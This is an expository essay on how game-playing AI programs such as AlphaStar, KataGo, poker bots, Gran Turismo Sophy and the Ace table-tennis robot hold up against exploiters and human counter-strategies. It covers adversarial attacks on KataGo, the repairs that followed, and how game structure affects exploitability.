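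An agent learns little from playing only the hardest opponents if it loses every game. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore weight opponents by f(x) = x(1 − x), where x is the agent's probability of winning, so they most often play opponents they beat about half the time.

The recorded human games also helped the league cover a wider range of strategies. In some training games, a main agent received extra reward for following the order of buildings and units from a randomly chosen human game. Training also penalized all agents for departing from the imitation policy. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units is very unlikely to discover air units by trial and error, because a half-learned air strategy loses.

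### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league in a smaller setup with one map and one race. They rated the main agents by Elo, on a scale where StarCraft's strongest standard built-in opponent scores 603. They measured exploitability by relative population performance, which is the expected result when two populations each play their best mixture of players.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
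|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters improved both measures, but they improved the population measure far more. This is good evidence that the exploiters found strategies that the main agents alone did not.

Another test used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. It measured each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

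| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | About 70% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | About 70% |

Self-play alone produced a strong agent that could no longer beat at least one of its earlier versions. Fictitious play reduced this problem, but the agent learned slowly. Combining self-play with prioritized opponents produced the highest-rated agent and avoided the problem.

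The Elo ratings in these tests come from games against early members of the full league and 17 agents that DeepMind had trained to follow particular strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. All of these opponents came from AlphaStar's own training methods, so the ratings do not measure how much exploiters helped against people who study the program. Human data also raised the rating more than exploiters did. Exploiters added 284 points, while removing human data lowered the rating from 1,540 to 149.

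The exploiters were specialists. The league contained about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. A cycle counted if each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. The newer main agents consistently beat the older ones and the old exploiters, so they had learned to handle many counter-strategies without becoming specialists themselves.

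DeepMind entered individual main agents on Battle.net, although the theoretical guarantees against exploitation in fictitious play and double oracle apply only to a mixture of policies. An opponent who faces the same agent every time can look for a strategy that beats just that agent.

### Different behavior, same problem

A population offers little protection if its members all lose to the same strategy. Many versions of PSRO therefore reward a new policy for differing from the existing ones as well as for winning. But policies can behave differently and still share a weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who spins around before choosing rock still loses to paper.

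Some methods avoid this by comparing results instead of behavior. They reward a policy for enlarging the range of payoffs that the population can produce, known as its gamescape. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) proves that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting closer to a Nash equilibrium. If rock, paper, scissors had a fourth move that lost to everything, a population of rock and this move would have a larger gamescape than rock alone, but paper would still beat the population's best strategy every round. In Zhang and Sandholm's number game, by contrast, a population containing only the highest number has no variety but is unexploitable.

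In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) tested how to choose varied opponents. They trained small networks to play three simple games: Pong, a cat-and-mouse chase, and a chase with two players on each side. The sides took turns training. In each round, one side learned to beat 50 fixed opponents that the researchers had selected from the other side's policies.

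One selection method compared pictures of the games and chose policies that looked different. Another had every candidate play the previous opponents and, for each candidate, ranked those opponents by how well they did against it. It then grouped candidates with similar rankings and took the best from each group. Two policies that look different but trouble the same opponents fall into one group because they pose much the same problem.

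Choosing opponents by appearance worked about as well as choosing them at random. In the cat-and-mouse game, the best cat from a typical run won 42% of its games with opponents chosen by appearance, 40% with random opponents and 57% with opponents chosen by rankings. The typical set produced with rankings also contained a cat that could catch any mouse in the final tournament, while with either of the other methods at least one mouse escaped every cat.

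Anne and colleagues also calculated a diversity score for each final set, but a higher score did not mean better counter-strategies. In the chase with two players on each side, random selection had the highest diversity scores, but sets chosen by rankings contained better replies to their hardest opponents. Even these sets were easy to exploit, since in a typical run three opponents were enough to beat every policy in the set at least once. All three games are very simple, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to StarCraft or Go.

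### When the league's best player is not the best outside it

Having a league's agents play one another is an easy way to measure them, but the resulting rankings can mislead. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) tested this with a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck, training agents in leagues with five recipes and evaluating them over 1.33 million games.

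The most useful comparison is between two training recipes that differ in one setting. Both used a league of fixed opponents, including earlier programs, a rule-based bot and a random player, and kept adding copies of the learning agent. One recipe required at least 40% of opponent choices to come from the fixed group. The other had no minimum, so the agent could spend more of its training playing copies of itself.

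The table also includes the recipe that did best inside the league, which used a different set of fixed opponents. The last column shows the average place when the 20 best agents from all the recipes played one another. The language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B, played from a text description of the same information.

| Recipe | Language models' wins | Wins against random player | Wins against rule-based bot | Average place |
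|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% minimum | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| No minimum, same fixed opponents | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| No minimum, opponents from one algorithm | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

The recipe with the minimum did best against every outside opponent but ranked near the bottom against other trained agents. Across the 20 agents, rank within the group was almost unrelated to rank against the language models. Ananda Kumar suggests that agents trained mostly against their own copies learn to beat players similar to themselves, while playing fixed opponents prepares them for unfamiliar play.

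Two of the outside opponents, the random player and the rule-based bot, were also in the training pool, so good results against them are unsurprising. The language models are a better test because no agent had practiced against them, but they were weak opponents. Qwen won only half its games against the random player. Ananda Kumar also ran each recipe with only one random seed, so another run might give a different ranking. The study shows that a league ranking can fail to predict results against outside opponents, but nobody trained an attacker against these agents, so it doesn't show that training against fixed opponents makes an agent harder to exploit.

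Even inside the league, a single ranking could not fully describe which agents beat which. Among the top 20 agents, 15% of the possible groups of three formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The agent with the second-highest rating in the final tournament lost 11 of its 19 matches, but it was rated that highly because it won the others by large margins.

Variety at the start of training did not help much either. Ananda Kumar trained one network to copy five algorithms and the rule-based bot, and it was weaker than the best of these six teachers. After league play, agents that began this way did worse than agents that had copied six versions of a single algorithm. The two groups also had different league opponents, so the teachers may not be the cause.

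### Whether a population is necessary

Some training methods stop self-play from cycling without using a population of opponents. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared seven training methods on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The games were versions of liar's dice, hidden-move tic-tac-toe and hidden-move Hex. Each has about 6 million to 27 million situations that a player can tell apart.

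Three of the methods were ordinary self-play, except that each update could change the policy only a little and a bonus rewarded the policy for keeping its choices random. In rock, paper, scissors, such a player shifts slightly from rock toward paper instead of switching completely, and the bonus pulls it back toward an even mixture. One of the three was proximal policy optimization, which OpenAI used to train OpenAI Five.

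Across 7,000 runs, neither PSRO nor a neural version of fictitious play did better than these simpler methods. PSRO did poorly in three of the five games, although in another it sometimes found an exact equilibrium. These results are stronger evidence than a league's internal ratings because the exploitability figures are exact.

Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious play, and each run lasted ten million steps. PSRO might improve with longer training, since it has to learn a new policy in every round. The games are also tiny compared with StarCraft, where a useful strategy may require thousands of correct steps before it brings any benefit. An exploiter that starts from human play may help much more there.

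### What limited exploiters can miss

Vinyals and colleagues report that main exploiters became less successful during training, and take this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on how good the exploiters were. A main exploiter trained for at most four billion steps before it was reset. At the league's training speed, that took less than a day, and it is about 2% of the steps that a main agent took over 44 days.

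The attacks on KataGo give a rough idea of what an exploiter might find with such a budget. The pass attack took 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, well under 2%, but even an early version of the cyclic attack took 7.6%. Go and StarCraft are too different for an exact comparison, but a league with short-lived exploiters could plausibly remove the weaknesses that take little compute to find and leave those that take more.

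More exploiters help only if they search in different places. If each has an independent 5% chance of finding a certain weakness, the chance that 100 of them all miss it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But if they all start from the same policy and none can reach the weakness from there within their training time, 100 failures are no more informative than one. AlphaStar's exploiters all started from imitations of human play, and training penalized them for moving away from it, whereas the cyclic attacker started from random weights.

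*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters given a goal to pursue were much better at finding weaknesses than exploiters trained as in AlphaStar. An ordinary exploiter's failure to find a weakness is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Smaller projects are more limited by how fast they can generate training data. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a StarCraft league, with one main agent and four exploiters, that generated data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed.

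Exploiters can still be useful without finding every weakness. Like these exploiters, people start from ordinary human strategies, but they have far less practice time than a machine and need a method simple enough to repeat. They are therefore most likely to find weaknesses that an exploiter starting from human play can also reach. Once training removes those weaknesses, people have to search further from normal play, where professionals missed KataGo's weakness for years. An attacker with a copy of the finished program has a large advantage over the league's exploiters because it can train for months against a fixed opponent.

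## Repairing a program after its weakness is found

Exploiters miss some weaknesses before release, so developers also have to repair a program after someone beats it. Opponents can then study the repaired version and look for another weakness. Four quantities decide who stays ahead in this race:

- Discovery time is how long opponents take to find a method that beats the current version.
- Repair time is how long the developers take to learn of the method and release a version that withstands it.
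- Attack cost is how much computing or practice the next successful method takes.
- Generalization is how many related weaknesses a repair removes along with the one that opponents used.

Suppose opponents take D months after each repair to find a new way to beat the program, and developers then take R months to fix the weakness. Opponents have a working method for R / (D + R) of the time, or a third of the time if D is six and R is three. Developers can lower this share by making repairs faster. Libratus, for example, computed additions to its strategy overnight. A repair that also blocks similar methods lowers the share too, because opponents take longer to find the next one that works.

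### KataGo's repairs from 2022 to 2024

KataGo's developers used adversarial training, which is further training on attacks or on positions that attacks produce. Beginning in December 2022, they started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. This gave KataGo practice with rings that it had not gotten from ordinary self-play. Go players online found more rings that KataGo misjudged, and the developers added those too.

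This worked against the original attacker. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games. The attacker had won every such game against the 2022 network. Wang's team trained the same attacker further against the repaired network. The retrained attacker moved the ring from the corner to the middle of one side and won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits, it won seven of 40.

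Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks. The last column of the table includes only the training each attacker received after its starting point. The original attacker started from random weights, the gift attacker from an early version of the original, and the other three from an attacker that had already learned to capture rings.

| KataGo network | Attack | Attacker's wins | Further training, in GPU-days |
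|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original ring | 97% at 4,096 visits | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | Ring at the side | 47% at 4,096 visits | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | Ring around a fixed inner shape | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | About 1,700 |
| May 2024 | Larger, longer ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 293 |

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks on the December network. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to 0%. The repair therefore took at most three months once the developers had the positions.

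The next ring attacker took only 293 more GPU-days to train, less than 1% of what KataGo's own training had used by then, and it was still improving when Tseng's team stopped. It won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker trained for that network won. This weakness therefore existed before the February repair, which did not fix it.

The falling numbers in the last column suggest that KataGo's repairs had not made the next attack much harder to train for someone who already had a ring attacker. They don't prove that attacks were getting easier to train, because the researchers stopped each run at a different point and used different training schedules.

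Changing the program while an attacker trained against it did not prevent attacks either. Tseng's team trained the first December attacker against KataGo networks released between August and December 2023, switching to newer ones as they appeared. KataGo was training on ring positions throughout.

### The gift attack

A surrounded group of stones in Go is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both. In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, the attacker leaves groups inside KataGo's territory that look dead because they lack a second eye. KataGo then places a stone next to one of its own where the attacker can capture both stones.

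KataGo gains nothing from this move, but the move would usually do little harm because KataGo could immediately take one stone back. Here, superko forbids the recapture because it would return the board to its position before the gift. The attacker uses the extra turn to complete a second eye, which brings the dead group back to life.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes one such game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when the gift was still harmless. Gifts at moves 344 and 366 revived groups in two parts of the board, and KataGo lost by 10.5 points.

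KataGo's network receives the moves that superko forbids as input, but when Wu examined its raw output in these positions, its predictions didn't change with the version of the rule. Wu's best guess is that the network learned to ignore superko, since the rule almost never matters and the same shape is harmless in most games. Older KataGo networks misjudge these positions too, so the weakness had probably gone unnoticed for some time.

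The mistake does its damage within two or three moves, so search finds it fairly easily, and the attack rarely works when the program searches with much more than 1,000 visits. The repair stopped the known version of the attack, but Tseng and colleagues do not report training a new gift attacker against the May 2024 network, so the repair's effect on other versions is unknown.

### Why each repair covers so few rings

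In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu blames a "combinatorial explosion" of possible cases. The result of a fight between surrounded groups depends on how many liberties each has, which ones they share, how large their eyes are and how many groups are involved.

A ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring's stones may be connected firmly or loosely. These features give 18 combinations, before counting the ring's size or the number of liberties each group has. An attacker needs only one combination that the network gets wrong, and has little reason to look for others after finding it. Its games therefore give the developers examples of only a small part of the problem.

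Ordinary fights vary as much as ring attacks do, but self-play produces huge numbers of them. Corrections learned from a few kinds of ring don't carry over well to the rest. People generalize much better. Tseng and colleagues expect that anyone who knows how to beat one ring attack could beat them all, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured.

Adding positions by hand has worked better for a narrower problem. Early versions of KataGo misplayed Mi's flying dagger, the corner sequence that Shin chose in 2026. The developers corrected this by adding positions from the sequence to training. A sequence that starts from one pattern in one corner has far fewer versions than a ring that can form almost anywhere.

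### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developers had to protect its ordinary strength and gave ring positions only a small share of training. Tseng's team tested whether a program would become safe if it trained against attacks more heavily and repeatedly. They started with the 2022 network and the original attacker, and each round had two stages:

1. The defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers stopped when its win rate against the attacker leveled off.
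2. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the new defender, until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or reached a limit on computing.

Games from earlier rounds stayed in the defender's training data, which probably helped it keep beating the earlier attackers. Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers play very poor Go.

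After nine rounds, the final defender beat all the earlier attackers but still lost to new ones. The attacker trained in the ninth round won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng's team also trained an attacker that had never met the defenders from the earlier rounds. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, after using about 5% as much computing as the final defender. This attacker leaves many of its own stones open to capture. The defender protects a link in its ring when it should capture some of those stones, and loses the whole ring.

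The defense did help when the program searched more. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of its games, and another new attacker won 5%, down from 91% at 512 visits. The original attacker had generalized quickly to high visit counts against the 2022 network, but the two new attackers stopped improving.

The final defender also lost only about 5% of its games to the attacker that Tseng's team had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network. The ninth-round attacker won 36% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits without training against it. Nine rounds of direct practice thus seem to have covered more kinds of ring than KataGo's added positions had.

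The nine defenses took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine attacks took 5,114, or 18 times as much. A developer who receives a finished attack from someone else only has to make the repair, but one who wants to find the weaknesses first has to run the attacks too. At the average for these nine rounds, 100 rounds would take about 60,000 GPU-days, nearly one and a half times what KataGo's whole training had used by May 2024, and nobody knows whether 100 would be enough.

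The rounds also show that a defender can still be vulnerable after an attack on it fails. The attacker made little progress in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, but the ninth-round attacker later beat all three of those defenders, even at 4,096 visits.

The extra training made the program slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 network won 66% of games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits, although the defender was still far stronger than any person.

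### Testing a transformer

Wu had traced the ring error partly to KataGo's convolutional network. A transformer can combine information from every part of the board within a single layer. If convolution were the underlying cause, a transformer trained by self-play should judge rings correctly.

Tseng's team trained a vision transformer from scratch for 563 GPU-days, using only games it played against itself. They estimate that it plays about as well as the best professionals at 32,768 visits and somewhat better at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, the project's page on the experiment. Ryan Li won the other game with Mi's flying dagger. The transformer had not trained on the positions that KataGo's developers had added to fix their program's weakness against the flying dagger.

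The transformer also misjudged rings. The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The researchers then built a ring on an 11×11 board in a position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 80%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%, which was about right.

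The test rules out convolution as a necessary cause, since a network without it makes the same kind of mistake. Convolution may still make the mistake worse, and a much deeper transformer might avoid it. Self-play remains a likely cause because all these programs learned that way, but Tseng's team didn't train a comparable program by another method. Their result is also weak evidence about how much computing an attack needs. Training the attacker further used 73% as much computing as the transformer's entire training, a far larger share than the attacks on KataGo needed.

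*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports better results for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In tests based on 24 games supplied by Wang's team, all containing rings, the original attacker's success rate fell from 70% to 24%. These tests measured protection against a known attack, which KataGo's repairs had also achieved. An attacker trained against the new network might do much better.

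### What a person can still do

Repairs to KataGo helped most against known attacks. They also made new attacks harder to develop, though less clearly and mainly when KataGo searched deeply. These results don't show whether the repairs made KataGo safe against people, who may be unable to copy the new attacks.

Pelrine studied the new attackers' games and then tried their methods without computer help.

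| Network | Method | Visits per move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1 | Won, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring around a fixed inner shape | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Larger ring | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | Won; the easiest of the four to carry out |

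Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network is superhuman at 64 visits. By that estimate, both of Pelrine's ring wins against it came at superhuman settings, but the gift win did not. To get a gift, a player has to keep the rest of the board balanced so that KataGo searches the right area, but not thoroughly enough to detect the danger. This takes more precision the more KataGo searches.

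The first ring method was hard for a different reason. Pelrine could build and surround the ring, but KataGo kept responding to the danger in time. In the game he won, he threatened to cut off a group attached to the ring. The move was natural and valuable in itself, and it also removed one of the ring's liberties. KataGo did not prevent the capture of the attached group and then missed its last chance to save the ring.

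The first repairs therefore made KataGo harder for a person to beat. Pelrine had won almost every game against an unrepaired KataGo-based program, but now needed more than 20 attempts to win once. Most of that protection disappeared when a machine found the larger ring, which was easier for him to copy and worked even when KataGo used eight times as much search. Each result rests on one win by one strong amateur, and he did not play the May 2024 network, so these games don't show how often people would beat KataGo today.

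A repair also protects only the copies that people update. KataGo's old networks are still available to download, and anyone who runs one gets its original weaknesses.

### KataGo in 2026

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. Some combinations still defeat it, and he considers the underlying research problem unsolved because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in such positions.

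KataGo has meanwhile changed its type of network. Version 1.16.5 let developers train transformers experimentally, but the engine could not yet play with them, according to KataGo's release notes. Version 1.17.0, released on July 29, 2026, was the first that could play with them. The project began moving its self-play to transformers in late August. In September, its developers said that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back, according to KataGo's training site. By November, KataGo's highest-rated network was a transformer.

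Nobody appears to have published a test of the cyclic attack, old or new, against these networks. The earlier transformer's failure suggests that they still misjudge some rings. But that network was much weaker and had no ring positions added to its training, so it is a poor guide to how often the new ones fail or how hard they would be to attack.

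## Properties of the game that help or hinder counter-strategy

How well a program withstands study by its opponents depends partly on the game it plays. KataGo misjudges rings of stones, and Go makes this fault easy to exploit because one captured ring usually decides the game and both players can see it happen. A poker program could make an equally serious mistake, but its opponents might play thousands of hands without noticing.

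### The spinning top

If strength were fully transitive, only a stronger player could beat a program, and there would be no room for counter-strategies. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that games people find interesting come close to this at the highest level. In its spinning-top model of a game's strategies, height represents general strength, and width represents how much the strategies at that height beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest at middling skill, where many styles beat some rivals and lose to others, and narrows again toward the strongest play, where a change of style makes less difference.

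Czarnecki and colleagues measured the width with a method they call Nash clustering. They take a table of results between many strategies, find its equilibrium and put every strategy that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster. Then they remove those strategies and repeat the process with the rest. Suppose strategy A beats all the others, E loses to all the others, and B, C and D beat one another in a cycle. The first cluster is A, the second is B, C and D, and the third is E, so the game is widest in the middle, like a spinning top.

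For each game, researchers built about 1,000 programs that searched to different depths or ran different numbers of simulations, including some that tried to lose. They grouped the programs into clusters, with larger clusters indicating more non-transitivity (A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A). The clusters were largest at middling strength in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and several other small games. Human games give similar results. *JiangJun* (2023) found the most non-transitivity at middling skill in over 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess). *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), which covers over a billion games, found that players had more trouble raising their ratings at levels where non-transitivity was high.

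The cyclic attack on KataGo doesn't fit this pattern. KataGo is near the top by ordinary standards, but it is part of a cycle in which it beats human professionals, they beat an attacker that plays like a beginner, and the attacker beats KataGo. In a sample of KataGo, the attacker and one professional, Nash clustering would put all three in the top cluster.

One could reply that the model describes ordinary strategies, not ones trained to exploit a single opponent. This is true of most of the measurements, since none of the small-game programs had trained against another. But AlphaStar's league, which Czarnecki and colleagues also analyzed, contained exploiters, and cycles began to appear as these joined. The league still had the shape of a spinning top, though the researchers caution that this may reflect AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself.

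The reply preserves the model but makes it much less useful for predicting lasting dominance, because people who study a program look for exactly the strategies the model leaves out. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves argue that cycles can cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people, since training may produce a very weak strategy that happens to beat its target. Go may also narrow at the top, with KataGo further from the top than its results suggest, since perfect play would not lose to the attacker. The model may still help explain why professionals missed the weakness for years, if strong, ordinary play gave them few different styles to try.

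### Hidden information

In a game without hidden information or chance, at least one optimal strategy involves no randomness, so a program can be completely predictable and still unbeatable. When players hide something or choose at the same moment, being predictable is usually a weakness. In Blotto, for example, each player secretly divides units among several fields and wins the fields where they have more. With ten units and five fields, placing two on each loses to 3-3-3-1-0, which in turn loses to 4-4-0-2-0.

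Czarnecki and colleagues found that Blotto's clusters kept growing as the strategies got stronger, because better players have to mix more placements. Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, seemed to behave the same way. To be safe in such games, a program has to choose among several styles in the right proportions, and opponents can exploit any error in those proportions.

But hidden cards also make that error hard to detect. Suppose a third of a program's bets in some situation should be bluffs, but two fifths are. An opponent would need to see the program's cards after about 200 of these bets to be reasonably sure it was bluffing too often. If the situation comes up once in 50 hands and the program shows its cards half the time, that would take about 20,000 hands. Each of the professionals who faced Libratus played 30,000. In Go, nothing is hidden, so anyone can examine every mistake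 after the game.

Hidden information also makes search a less reliable protection. Searching can make a program easier to exploit if its model of how the opponent plays is wrong, as happened with unsafe subgame solving in poker.

### How chance slows discovery

Luck makes it harder to tell whether an idea works. If s is the standard deviation of the result of one hand and e is the average profit from a new tactic, a 95% interval around that profit excludes zero after about

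n = (1.96 × s / e)² hands.

The table assumes a standard deviation of 10 big blinds a hand.

| Profit per hand, in big blinds | Hands needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 1,537 |
| 0.05 | 153,664 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 million |

Professionals commonly aim for an edge of 0.05 big blinds a hand against weaker players. Four people who together played 6,000 hands a day, the pace of the Libratus match, would need about 154,000 hands to confirm that edge. That would take almost 26 days, and the match lasted 20. Even after 154,000 hands, they would miss the edge about half the time because of luck. For an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 314,000 hands.

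Chance makes small weaknesses much harder to detect than large ones. The attack that won more than three big blinds a hand from poker programs in 2016 would have shown a clear profit within an evening. Luck therefore most protects programs that are already close to equilibrium, and makes them look even safer than they are.

Luck also produces false leads. If players test 20 useless ideas and accept any that passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate, they have a 64% chance of accepting at least one. They can reduce the effect of luck by playing the same cards from both sides, as Polaris's opponents did in 2007. If this halved the standard deviation, they would need only a quarter as many hands.

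A single win against KataGo is strong evidence that an amateur's method works, because an amateur who plays normally has practically no chance in an even game. The player can also see from the game record which moves led to the capture. Even a defeat can be useful if the player captured the ring but fell too far behind elsewhere.

### Lasting damage, longer games and more players

In Go, one serious mistake can give the opponent an advantage that lasts for the rest of the game. If a program had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal mistake on each of 110 moves, it would make at least one in about 10% of its games. An opponent who knows how to set up the mistake can make it far more likely.

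In the form of no-limit poker that researchers use, a mistake can cost at most 200 big blinds, and both players start the next hand with equal stacks. A counter-strategy in poker therefore has to win money over many hands, while one in Go has to work only once per game.

Longer games allow more counter-strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues proved this with an artificial construction in which each player uses early moves to signal a number identifying their strategy, reads the opponent's number, and then deliberately wins or loses according to a table. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single long cycle. The length of the cycle depends on how much the players can signal before the result is settled. Tic-tac-toe allows enough signaling for 47 strategies, while Go allows enough for a cycle of at least 2^1000. The proof shows that such cycles exist, but nobody would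 play this way to win, so it doesn't show that people could find a useful one.

A long game gives a person time to carry out a slow plan, such as surrounding a ring of stones in Go or repeatedly raiding a StarCraft base. It also gives the program more chances to recover, so length alone doesn't favor either side.

Having more than two players removes the equilibrium guarantee, but it can also make a weakness less valuable to the person who finds it. At a six-player poker table, that person faces the program alone in only some hands, and everyone else can profit from the same mistake. A team, however, can try things that a single player cannot, such as attacking several of OpenAI Five's buildings at once.

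### Changes to the rules

A rule change can make a program's training out of date. A program that searches can generate legal moves under the new rules, but its network will still evaluate positions as it learned to under the old ones. The best moves may also change, as they did on the 4×7 Go board under superko. A program without search depends even more on its training. OpenAI had to keep training OpenAI Five as Dota's publisher released new versions.

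Smaller changes can also matter. According to Scientific American, Sony AI trained a separate version of its racing program, Gran Turismo Sophy, for each combination of car and track. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that can fail if the lighting makes the track look different from its training data. Human pilots cope with such changes easily.

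This limit is not permanent. The Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (2026) reports that MonoRace, a drone system from Delft University of Technology, beat three former world champions at a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi, although the organizers supplied the drones and designed the track.

Rule changes can also hinder people studying a program for weaknesses. A Dota update may remove the item or tactic that an exploit depends on. Go's rules are much more stable, so a method that beats a Go program should keep working as long as the program isn't updated.

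### Speed and precision

A program can also win because it reacts faster or moves more accurately than a person, even if its plan is no better. Racing and ball games offer this advantage, but chess, Go and poker offer almost none of it. DeepMind limited how quickly AlphaStar could act, partly to reduce this advantage.

Gran Turismo Sophy is a good example because Sony AI tested it both alone and in traffic. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) divides racing into car control, tactics, etiquette and strategy. It reports progress in the first three but describes the program as "lacking strategic savvy". Sophy chooses steering and speed ten times a second and can't brake harder than a person, but it learned to brake at more precise moments. On one track, its average lap was about as fast as the best lap by any of more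 than 17,700 human players.

In July 2021 the program beat three leading drivers in solo time trials by between 0.2 and 1.8 seconds a lap. But faster laps were not enough when the cars raced one another at the same event, where a team of four human drivers beat a team of four Sophy cars 86 points to 70, according to Inverse. After Sony AI modified the program, its team won the October rematch 104–52.

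Wurman and colleagues found that self-play left Sophy unprepared for some human driving. Copies of Sophy brake late and precisely, so a program trained only against them may run into the back of a person who brakes slightly early, and receive a penalty. If its opponents always drive on the right, it learns to pass only on the left, and a person could block it by driving on the left. The team added slower and older opponents to training, and used simple controllers to make cars follow lines that self-play rarely produced. These changes exposed Sophy to more kinds of driving, much as exploiters exposed AlphaStar to more strategies.

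Swift had a clearer physical advantage. It responded in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average. It also flew the fastest race by half a second. Yet it won only 15 of its 25 races against three champions, and if the two sides were evenly matched, it would win at least that many about one time in five. Of its ten losses, four involved hitting the other drone, four involved hitting a gate, and only two came from being slower.

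Ace, Sony AI's table tennis robot, is harder to classify. The company's Michael Spranger told Euronews (2026) that the aim was to give it physical abilities comparable to a person's and have it win through decisions, tactics and, to some extent, skill. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team based its reach and speed on measurements of skilled players. Ace can swing its racket at 22 meters per second, slightly faster than the 20 meters per second the paper uses for an elite player's smash.

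Ace still gains a lot from execution. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 21% of its serves won the point directly in matches against elite players. In rallies against professionals, it hit the ball about as fast as they did but with less spin than their best shots. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medalist who lost to it, was most impressed by its consistency and by how early it moved into position.

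Ace lost both of its matches against professionals in April 2025, according to Gizmodo, and won one of two that December. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists wins against seven of eight professionals between February and April 2026. Mukai and colleagues count eight wins out of nine, perhaps because one player, Shiomi, faced Ace on two dates.

### Planning around an execution advantage

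In a solo time trial, a driver can't slow the program down, so the only way to beat it is to drive faster. When opponents can affect each other, a person can try to steer play toward situations where speed and precision matter less. How well this works depends on the size of the program's advantage. On the track where Sophy's advantage was smallest of the three, 0.2 seconds a lap adds up to a little over one second in a six-lap race, which a driver could plausibly recover with a well-timed pass or block. On the longest track, the gap comes to almost 13 seconds over seven laps, and a driver could probably recover that only if the program made a serious mistake.

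Swift had an obvious weakness of this kind because it ignored its opponent. It flew for the fastest expected time even when it was far ahead, while a person with a clear lead could slow down to avoid a crash. It had also never learned to recover from a crash. Swift lost four of its 25 races by hitting a gate. At that rate, a pilot who stayed out of its way, flew safely and waited for it to hit a gate would win about 16% of the time, less often than the champions did by racing it directly.

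Table tennis player Rui Takenaka, who has both won and lost matches against Ace, noticed that it returned complex spin when served complex spin. A simple "knuckle" serve produced a simpler return, which Takenaka could attack on the next shot. In comments published by Onmanorama (2026), Takenaka called this the key to winning. The serve kept Ace out of the exchanges it handled best.
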